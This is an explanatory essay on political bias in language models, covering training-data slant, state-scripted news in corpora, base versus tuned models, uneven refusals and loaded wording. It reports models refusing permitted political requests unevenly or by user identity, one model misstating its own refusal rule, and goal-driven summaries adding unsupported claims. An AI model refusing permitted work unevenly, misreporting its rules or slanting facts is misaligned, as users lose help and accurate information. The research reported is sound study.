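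| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

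Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, including the pretraining text. The imbalance is much greater in the post-training data, which supports part of the case for blaming tuning.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model got every statement in 72 versions and answered each version 30 times. The researchers grouped the answers into eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the training text, they had another language model count the documents supporting ($S$) and opposing ($O$) each policy, and calculated

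$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

If 600 documents support a policy and 400 oppose it, the score is 0.2.

Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the text's scores and the models' scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For Olmo 3's base model, the correlation was already 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the dataset, and it was 0.96 after training on example answers. The base model also leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions, though more weakly. This makes it unlikely that slant first appears in tuning.

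However, these correlations can't show that the text caused the answers, and each rests on only eight issues. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers. The stances in the pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Olmo 3's training text about as well as its own. A factor common to all the comparisons could explain part of the result. For instance, free childcare may be easier to endorse than to oppose, for both writers and models.

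The labels are also imperfect. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The researchers counted centrist texts as neutral, along with recipes and football reports, although centrist texts take political positions too. For example, a column recommending a 5% limit on rent increases would probably have been among the about 94% of pretraining documents labeled neutral.

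The datasets' makers cleaned them in different ways, but the datasets all lean the same way on each of the eight issues and differ only in how strongly. So filters seem to have more influence over whose writing and which subjects a model reads than over the text's overall political direction.

Ceron and colleagues call real political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal opportunity could extend to defences of Nazism. They would rather developers document what is in the training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it, than include equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

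### Text that a government wrote

An organisation with enough money can change what a model is trained on by publishing a lot. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied this in China, where officials script some newspaper articles word for word. They collected about 530,000 scripted articles and 199,000 others from an app that spreads official news, then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long matching passages.

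The researchers found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have removed few of them. Commercial models were evidently trained on such text too. When the researchers gave them the first half of a distinctive official phrase, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time.

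To test whether this text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave the open model Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and about the same subjects, and on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. Each copy then went through standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China. The other documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

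Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. It also shows that a slant from pretraining can survive a round of ordinary tuning. But they added the articles after the original pretraining, to a model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and both of these conditions may have made the model easier to influence. A company that mixes the same articles into trillions of other words might see a smaller effect. The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

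Commercial models show a pattern consistent with the Llama experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but split about evenly on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, models' answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment because writers in those countries may view their governments more warmly even without censorship.

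In the earlier example, view B had an advantage because its holders wrote more. A government can create a similar imbalance by making its critics write less. Waight and colleagues add that state-owned outlets often publish their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge subscribers. A program that copies free articles will then collect more of the government's side, even if the engineers running it have no interest in Chinese politics.

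### Base models compared with tuned ones

A base model's politics are hard to test because the model may not answer the question. It might continue a questionnaire with another question, or choose the same option every time. Random answers average out near the middle of a political scale, so a base model can get a centrist score without having centrist tendencies. The later *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on orientation tests, but three other methods showed a very slight lean to the left. The paper suggests that incoherent answers may explain the difference.

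Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get usable answers from some base models. They showed a model how a Swiss member of parliament had answered 60 policy questions and had it predict that person's answer to another. They repeated this for up to 192 members and seven statements about values, and defined a model's bias as

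$$\text{average predicted probability of "yes"} - \text{actual share of "yes"}.$$

A model that mirrored these politicians perfectly would have an error of zero on every statement. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 9 percentage points, and the tuned version by about the same. On whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, the base model overestimated agreement by 21 points and the tuned model underestimated it by 26.5. In the smaller 8B version, tuning more than doubled the average error, from 13 points to 29, as defenders of base models would expect. However, an older Olmo base model answered "no" to everything.

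*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which GPT-3, then with little tuning, summarised texts from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and the researchers think much of it reflected American values. Summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the originals. The examples were hand-picked and the model no longer exists, so they show that a lightly tuned model can change the values in a text, but not how often this happens.

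Tuning can also override what a model learned before. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on example answers with different proportions of Democratic and Republican positions. On the questions covered in training, the copy trained only on Republican examples agreed with Democratic positions 0% of the time, the one trained on an even mixture 51%, and the one trained only on Democratic examples 98%. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise finds that training on example answers largely sets the values a model expresses, and that the usual preference training afterwards changes them little.

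So tuning does shape a model's politics, but a model without tuning has politics too. Waight and colleagues' post-training also left in place a slant that the scripted news had introduced, perhaps because the tuning examples were in English and contained little about China. Tuning seems to determine a model's answers on the subjects it covers, while pretraining text probably matters more on the many subjects it doesn't.

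The advice to tune less is also difficult to follow, because a base model often doesn't answer questions and needs some examples of answering to become a usable assistant. Even unpolitical examples can change a model's political leanings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training models on ordinary tasks, including summarising and answering questions, significantly changed their scores on two political tests.

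### The base model as a reference point

A more modest defence of base models survives all this. A developer can use one to measure what tuning changed, whether or not the base model is neutral. Surveyors measure the height of a hill from sea level without supposing that hills ought to be at sea level. If a base model's slant is $b$ and the assistant's is $a$, then tuning contributed

$$a-b.$$

For Llama 3.1 70B and the statement about parents, the difference is $-26.5-21=-47.5$ points. The developer can see from this that tuning had a large effect on this subject and that the tuning examples about families are worth checking.

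A difference between the base model's score and the assistant's is not in itself a reason to undo the tuning. Suppose a base model leans 10 points towards landlords, and tuning moves it 10 points towards tenants. The assistant then has no slant on this measure, and halving the effect of the tuning would bring back 5 points of the original slant. The comparison also requires a test that works on both models, which is why Haller and colleagues' method is useful. Even with such a test, the comparison misses anything the base model had already picked up from instructions and chatbot text, as Olmo 3's base model did.

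### An experiment that would settle more

Retraining on rebalanced text would show how much pretraining contributes. Researchers could train the same model from scratch on two corpora that differ only in how much of the text about rents supports a cap, repeat this several times to allow for chance, and then tune every copy with the same examples. If the two groups differed by 20 points before tuning and 2 points after, tuning would matter far more than the corpus on this question. If they still differed by 15 points, the developer would have to pay attention to the corpus as well. Varying the tuning examples too would show whether some kinds of tuning erase the difference and others preserve it.

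According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that political biases in pretraining text carry over into later tasks. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the training data to future work. One obstacle is the computing power required. The Olmo 3 engineers could try many mixtures because their test models were tiny, but models that small do no better than chance on many multiple-choice questions, so political tests would hardly work on them. Olmo 3's training data is public, so a laboratory with enough computing power could rebalance the data and train a new model from scratch.

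The experiment would show how strongly a corpus affects the answers, but the researchers would still have to decide what a balanced corpus is. In the example of the 90 people and the 10, view A would make up 90% of the text if they weighted it by people, 50% if by views, and 23% if by pages.

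## Whether refusals, selection and order carry values

A developer that can't balance its training text might still try to keep its assistant out of disputes. It could train the assistant to decline to take part, or to give only facts and leave the judgement to the user. Post-training largely sets both habits, so changing them takes far less work than rebuilding a corpus.

### Criticising people in power

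An assistant that declines requests stays out of disputes only if it declines evenly. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested how readily ten models from six companies criticise governments and leaders. (The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.) In March 2026 its researchers sent each model seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and sent each request five times, which gave 13,524 usable replies.

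The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick for the freer places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to write a flyer about Turkey's president included the claim that it couldn't make such material about any political figure, whatever the country. The model wasn't following that rule, and models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable.

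The gap varied a lot between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of these requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones. GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24% respectively, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in either group. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech, so restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation. The Board couldn't determine the cause. Its sample of ten hand-picked places was also small, and newer models have replaced many of the models it tested.

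The models' opinions only partly favoured the same governments as their refusals. When they answered yes-or-no questions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But they were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, and 57% of the replies advising against it there mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer places. A model may therefore refuse out of something like concern for protesters' safety and still shield the government they want to criticise. Someone in Brisbane can legally hand out a flyer about Xi, so refusing to help them does little to protect them.

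### How a refusal becomes a habit

An assistant can end up protecting a particular king without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a developer's guidelines tell raters to prefer the reply less likely to put someone in danger. The raters see a request for a flyer against a king whose country jails people for insulting him. 70% prefer a refusal because they are thinking of the protesters, and 30% prefer the flyer.

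In the standard reward model, a 70% preference gives the refusal a score $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, above the flyer's. If the model was equally likely to refuse or comply beforehand, and $\beta$ is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting from that earlier version, the odds of refusal after ideal training are

$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the assistant refuses 70% of the time, just as the raters would. When $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds of refusal are about 69 to 1, so it refuses almost 99% of the time. The raters who wanted the flyer then have almost no influence, although the guidelines contained no instruction to ignore them.

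A model can also refuse requests of a kind that no rater saw, because it learns which features of a request tend to go with refusal, and these may not be the features the guidelines were about. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity. The most likely explanation is that the model reacted to English wording that resembled wording in its safety training.

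Some models are also more likely to refuse requests in general. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests about gaining power or taking it from others, along with control requests. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, and models that refused more requests of one type tended to refuse more of every type, including the controls. So a high refusal rate on a political subject doesn't by itself show that a model has a stance on it.

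### Which harms come first

A refusal rule has to rank harms, because it permits some risks and forbids others. The models in *PowerBench* refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's, and 23.6% of requests that combined the two. Most people would probably accept that order in the abstract. But a strike reduces an employer's power, and people disagree about whether an assistant should be more cautious about the strike than about the employer's attempts to prevent it.

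Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated two factors that political refusals might depend on, the government concerned and the chance that people will organise. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent requests, changing only the cities and the word for the government to set each in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four models from Chinese companies refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in the democracy and 28.5% of those in the invented place. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

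The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in *support* of a government, but only 23.6% of requests to express support without organising anyone. This pattern fits a priority that puts the danger of organised crowds above people's freedom to gather, since simply protecting governments from criticism would give little reason to refuse their supporters. Such a priority is a value judgement even when the models apply it to both a government's supporters and its critics.

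The same models refused 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such criticism, three of them correctly labelled it non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could distinguish it from attempts to organise people. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may have made the models refuse broadly to avoid legal trouble, or that the refusals may come from training against other harms or from state media in the training text. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

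A refusal can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions with short user biographies. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative, 1.6 times its rate for liberals. The gap between users of different races was even wider. This model is old and small, but it shows that a model can refuse one user and help another even when the first user's request is no more dangerous.

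### Two true answers

An assistant that gives only facts avoids refusing, but it still has to select them. Suppose a town has closed its high street to cars for a year, and everyone accepts six results. Visitor numbers rose by 12%, injuries fell from nine to four, and air pollution fell by a fifth. Sales at furniture and hardware shops fell by 8%, buses took four minutes longer, and the disabled parking moved 200 metres away. A resident asks whether to make the closure permanent, and the assistant might give either of these answers:

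> Visitor numbers rose by 12% during the trial and air pollution fell by a fifth. Buses took four minutes longer, but injuries fell from nine to four.

> Sales at furniture and hardware shops fell by 8% during the trial, and the disabled parking moved 200 metres away. Injuries fell from nine to four, but buses took four minutes longer.

Both answers contain only true sentences, and neither makes a recommendation. Yet most readers would probably conclude from the first that the trial went well and from the second that it went badly. Two of the four facts appear in both answers, but the first ends with the injuries and the second with the buses, so even the shared facts suggest opposite conclusions.

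The assistant could include all six results, but a real trial would also produce figures on noise, deliveries, rents in the side streets and takings at every shop. Telling the assistant to give the most important facts doesn't settle which to include, because a wheelchair user and a café owner will rank them differently. A developer could ask both campaigns for their three best facts, which would be fairer than letting the model choose, but the developer would still have to decide which campaigns to ask.

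Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how one-sided selection affects readers. They showed 2,004 American adults a page of twelve search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results gave benefits, four gave harms and four were neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew only on the benefits or only on the harms. Although the summary added no information to the page, it moved attitudes toward the side it presented by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with no summary.

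The shift was modest and came from one short reading. Some of the material also contained false claims, so the experiment didn't test true facts alone. Still, it shows that a selective summary can influence people even when they have the omitted facts in front of them, whereas chatbot users often see only the answer.

Models also often omit facts when nobody asks them to. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) sorted models' faulty answers about historical events by type. Depending on the model, between 71.5% and 86.3% of these answers left out or softened the central facts or gave a false balance. Checking only for false sentences would miss many of them.

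### Order and caveats

An answer that includes all six facts about the high street still has to put them in some order. Pairing each of the three favourable facts with each of the three unfavourable ones gives nine pairs. In a balanced order, the favourable fact would come first in exactly half of the pairs. Nine is odd, so if the facts come one at a time, the closest the assistant can get is five to four. Shuffling the facts for each user would balance the order only on average.

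In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) used this kind of count to measure how an employer's goal changes an answer. In each of 160 scenarios, they gave a model three favourable and three unfavourable facts and asked for a summary. The instructions came in two versions, neither of which told the model to mislead anyone. One was neutral, and the other gave the model a role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan.

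Across 12 models and settings, the summaries included about 99% of the facts with or without a goal. But with a goal, the favourable fact in a pair came first more often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and the model added that a restriction kept premiums low, which none of the supplied facts supported.

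Another model did most of the scoring, so the researchers had two people compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which were goal-driven. The two people judged the goal-driven summary more misleading in 56% of the pairs with the highest distortion scores, compared with 14% of those with the lowest. Neutral instructions didn't remove emphasis. The neutral summary of the insurance plan gave all six facts and then repeated the main drawbacks under the heading "Key Consideration". A cautious family might welcome the repetition, but repeating the drawbacks is still a choice to stress risk.

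There is less evidence that order changes what readers think. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans judged four products, and an AI summary influenced them more when they saw it before other customers' reviews than after. Xu and colleagues found that a summary at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Both experiments moved a whole summary, not the sentences within an answer, so they only indirectly support worrying about which campaign comes first.

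Caveats are easier to compare, because a reviewer can make the same request about a different subject. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, and it produced a ten-point critique. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Someone who saw only one of these replies might find it reasonable.

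### Are these faults or unavoidable choices?

Defenders of neutrality can reply that this evidence shows only that some models are badly made. Three of the Board's ten models showed almost no gap between the two groups of governments, so the gap is not inevitable. Uneven refusals also may not reflect a preference for one side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models mirrored questions about international conflicts. Qwen3.5-122B fully refused one version but not the other in 18% of pairs, while Gemma-4-31B never did. The paper attributes these uneven refusals to models rejecting scenarios they treat as implausible, which developers could fix by training them to accept a stated hypothetical.

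Phan and colleagues show that training can reduce such differences. They trained a small model on about 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro grading its replies. On political topics, the grader gave the most credit for balance to replies midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. That credit was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so the model couldn't do well by being evasive. On a separate test of paired political requests, the share it treated evenly rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers warn that if the two samples are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

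Developers also have to find the faults before they can fix them. In the Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who studies AI and misinformation at Esade Business School, suggested that they test models in several languages. The results of Liu and colleagues support this, since the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing users to official channels, but only 2% in English. A test that counted only open refusals would miss many of these deflections.

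These replies show that an uneven refusal doesn't prove that every refusal rule is partisan. But a developer who removes the unevenness must still choose how much to refuse. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter, and a model that refused them all would treat governments just as equally. Choosing between these policies means weighing free expression against possible danger. Refusing every flyer would also suit governments better than their critics, at least compared with an assistant that helps. An even-handed rule can therefore be value-laden, and whether it is also partisan depends on whether either side has reason to object.

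One way to settle the dispute would be to find a refusal rule that every side accepts both before and after learning whom it affects. "No flyers that call for violence" is a plausible candidate for two campaigns in the same city. For both groups of governments, the models the Oversight Board tested already refused more than 90% of requests to justify or joke about violence against the authorities. The campaigns might still disagree about whether a slogan is a threat, so the test should include borderline slogans.

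The other way would be to prove that no such rule exists. This is easy for some sides. The Board holds that people everywhere have a right to criticise their leaders, while Chinese regulations require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power. If someone in Beijing asks for a protest flyer against Xi, no rule can satisfy both the Board and the regulations, because the assistant must either write the flyer or not. Refusing only inside China would help the protester in Brisbane but not the one in Beijing. This proof doesn't apply to two campaigns under the same laws that both want their own flyers written. For them, someone would have to show that every possible rule gives one campaign a reason to object, and none of these experiments was designed to show that.

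## Whether neutral words exist for disputed subjects

An assistant that writes flyers for both campaigns still has to call the subject of the dispute something. Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge was captured in a civil war. The assistant could call the people who captured it terrorists, freedom fighters, rebels or armed men. "The terrorists captured it on Tuesday" asserts only the date, but it presupposes that they were terrorists. A reader who doesn't object has accepted that judgment without hearing an argument for it. If the user wrote "terrorists" in the question, an assistant that answers only "On Tuesday" still leaves the word unchallenged.

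The phrase "armed men" seems to describe a group without judging it, although the group's supporters might complain that it makes them sound like robbers. Some critics of neutrality conclude that nobody can talk about a disputed subject without taking a side, but that is true only if every available word carries a judgment.

### Whether description and evaluation come apart

"Terrorist" is a thick term, a word that describes and evaluates at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) lists "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as thick terms and contrasts them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". The philosopher Bernard Williams popularized the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that the facts determine whether a thick term applies, and that applying it usually gives people a reason to act.

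In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" to argue against the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, while a historian who writes that a king was cruel may be explaining why his subjects rebelled. Putnam thought people could use the word both to criticise and to explain without changing its meaning.

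Other philosophers think they can split such a word into a description and an attitude. "Cruel" might mean "knowingly causes suffering", plus disapproval, and a neutral speaker could keep the description and drop the disapproval. John McDowell argued in 1981 that the description alone wouldn't pick out the right cases. For example, a surgeon who sets a bone without anaesthetic on a battlefield knowingly causes suffering but isn't cruel. Adding "needlessly" fixes the definition, but people need values to decide which suffering is needless. McDowell doubted that someone who didn't see the point of calling things cruel could predict how others would use the word in new cases.

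Philosophers still disagree about whether neutral words can replace a thick term such as "cruel", which both describes and evaluates. An atheist can learn fairly well what believers will call blasphemous, which suggests that people can follow a thick term without sharing the attitude behind it. An assistant rarely needs to settle the dispute, because McDowell's argument is about finding a substitute for "cruel" that works in every case. When describing one king, the assistant can report that he had debtors flogged and let the reader decide whether to call that cruel, though it still has to choose which of the king's acts to report.

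Words that aren't thick terms can also signal a side. Britain and Argentina both claim the islands called the Falklands in English and the Malvinas in Spanish. Neither name expresses praise or condemnation, but using "Malvinas" in English suggests support for Argentina, simply because of who else uses that name.

### Plainer words and rival words

Slurs are easy to replace, because the group nearly always has an ordinary name that an assistant can use without losing information. Many slogans also have a plainer equivalent. For example, opponents of the US federal tax on large inheritances call it the "death tax", but its name in the tax code is the estate tax.

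Some subjects have no short name that both sides accept as neutral. "Fetus" is the medical word, but many opponents of abortion hear it as a denial that there is a child. "Unborn child" implies that there is one, which the other side disputes. "Illegal immigrant" labels the whole person illegal, not just an act, and "undocumented immigrant" can make the offence sound like missing paperwork. But rival names aren't always equally good. "Invasion" accurately describes what Russia's army did in Ukraine in 2022, and "special military operation" is a euphemism, no matter who uses them.

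Even a plain term can become partisan. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of American newspapers by their vocabulary. They found 1,000 phrases that one party's members had used much more than the other's in Congress in 2005, then calculated whether each newspaper's language was closer to that of a Republican or a Democrat. "Death tax" was strongly Republican, as one would expect, but "estate tax" was strongly Democratic, presumably because many Republicans had stopped using it.

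So the measure shows who uses a phrase, but not whether anyone would object to it. A Republican who always says "death tax" might not object to an encyclopedia article called "Estate tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro note that they compare newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. They also found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant, and owners much less. A local paper can use the words its readers like, but an assistant with users in both parties can't please them all this way.

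### How far wording moves people

The best-known evidence that wording affects judgement comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In the mid-1980s, it asked randomly chosen groups differently worded questions about whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Rasinski analysed the results in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. In 1985, 65.2% said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.8% said so about "welfare". The figures for 1986 were 62.8% and 23.1%.

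Smaller changes in wording also affected answers. In 1986, 17.7% of respondents thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", compared with 48.2% for "solving the problems of big cities".

Rasinski concludes that wording often changes what people take the question to be about. "Welfare" may bring to mind wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" brings to mind people in need. Another explanation is that loaded words sway people without firm opinions. Wording should then mainly affect people with less education and political moderates, but Rasinski found no consistent pattern of this kind. In 1984 the change of wording about cities moved people who had been to college by 33 points and those who hadn't finished high school by 19.

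If Rasinski is right, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" differ somewhat in meaning, so wording alone may not explain the 45-point gap. Someone could consistently want less spent on existing welfare programmes and more on helping the poor in other ways. An assistant that replaces a user's loaded word with a milder one may therefore change the question. For example, a user who asks whether welfare discourages work could fairly object to an answer about assistance to the poor.

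Not every rival label had a large effect. The survey also compared "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries", and "national defense" with a longer phrase about the military and armaments. Neither change in wording had a significant effect in all three years.

### The words models choose and the words they follow

David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* adapts Gentzkow and Shapiro's method to language models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* starts from two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases, one typical of each party's speeches in Congress. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then calculated

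$$D(\text{model},\text{Democrats})-D(\text{model},\text{Republicans}),$$

where $D$ measures how much two sets of phrase frequencies differ. A negative result means that the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'. Every conversational model came out negative. The method seems to measure something real, since the partisan phrases in articles from 48 news outlets correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

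But the lists mix rival names for the same thing with phrases that only name a topic. "Domestic violence" and "minimum wage" are on the Democratic list, and "fiscal year" and "marine corps" are on the Republican one. A model that mentions the minimum wage hasn't picked one side's name for it, because both sides call it that. Rozado adds that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. The models are also old. A sharper test would ask current models questions that use neither side's term, and count how often they write "undocumented" and how often "illegal".

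Researchers have better evidence about how models react to a user's words. In *Framing the Narrative*, ten models answered pairs of questions that differed only in their contested terms. One question was whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 and subtracted the average for one side's wording from the average for the other's. The average difference was 0.74 points, with answers leaning towards the side whose terms the question used.

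Changing the terms made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2%. The closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%. Developers can evidently build a model whose position rarely changes with the user's vocabulary.

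The effect was largest for Gaza, at 1.10 points, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28. It hardly varied between questions about the US, the UK and Australia. Some of the paired terms differ in what they claim. "Unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began, so a model may be responding to that claim rather than to the label. The researchers acknowledge this. They scored the models' positions, so their results don't show how often a model repeats the user's word.

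A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that three models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question.

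*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, got perfect scores in both languages, though people who regard Taiwan as part of China would presumably dispute the scoring criteria.

These experiments also measured positions rather than names, but the two are hard to separate across languages. A user who asks about the islands in Spanish will normally write "Malvinas" without meaning anything political by it. A model that treats the name as a sign of the user's politics would misread most Spanish speakers.

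### What developers' rules leave open

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should use "neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) repeats the rule and generally lets businesses that build on Claude change it. Neither document lists neutral terms or explains how to recognise one. The words "where possible" allow for subjects without a neutral term, but don't specify how Claude should handle them.

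Terminology is not one of the three things that Anthropic's paired test scores, and any test that compares replies to opposing requests can miss a loaded word that appears in both. Suppose an assistant writes one speech for a bill on driving licences and one against it, and both use the term "undocumented immigrants". The speeches could be equally long and well argued, but the bill's opponents would have to replace their rivals' term before using their speech.

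OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a model loses marks for putting a user's phrase in scare quotes, because this dismisses the user's view, and for language that mirrors and amplifies the user's stance. One test question begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks about using the military at the border. A model would lose marks for putting "invaded" in scare quotes or for agreeing that the country faces an invasion, so it needs another word, and the evaluation doesn't specify one. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

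### Four remedies for one term

A developer could write a more specific rule. Suppose a state is voting on whether immigrants whom some call "illegal" and others call "undocumented" may hold driving licences, and users ask an assistant about the bill.

One remedy is to give both sides' words and attribute them. This is accurate and tells readers which words to expect from each side. But one term has to come first, and a ten-sentence answer can't repeat both terms and their attributions each time. The United Nations uses a shorter form, writing "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English documents and "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)" in Spanish ones, so the order depends on the language. Giving both names also treats them as equally good, which would be a mistake for "invasion" and "special military operation".

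A longer description often works better. The assistant could write "people living in the country without legal permission". Many people on both sides could probably accept this, because it mentions the breach of the law without using it to label the person. But the longer phrase has to be exact, and that exposes another dispute that a vaguer term would have hidden, about whom the bill should cover. Someone waiting for an asylum hearing, for example, may have permission to stay until a judge decides. The description leaves that person out, but some of the bill's opponents would count them as an illegal immigrant.

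The assistant could instead follow a published style guide. Many American newspapers use the Associated Press stylebook, which in April 2013 stopped accepting "illegal immigrant". It kept "illegal" for actions, as in "illegal immigration", and advised against "undocumented" except in quotations. A developer that adopts the guide gets a consistent rule that outsiders can look up, and its staff can't adjust the wording to suit their own views. But the Associated Press's editors then choose the words, and people who think those editors lean left will not consider the result neutral.

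The fourth remedy is to use whatever word the user does, which avoids lecturing people about their vocabulary. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, quotes a line from one version of Claude's system prompt under which Claude "does not correct the person's terminology", and objects that such instructions reinforce what users already believe. The line only partly adopts this remedy, because it doesn't require Claude to repeat the user's words.

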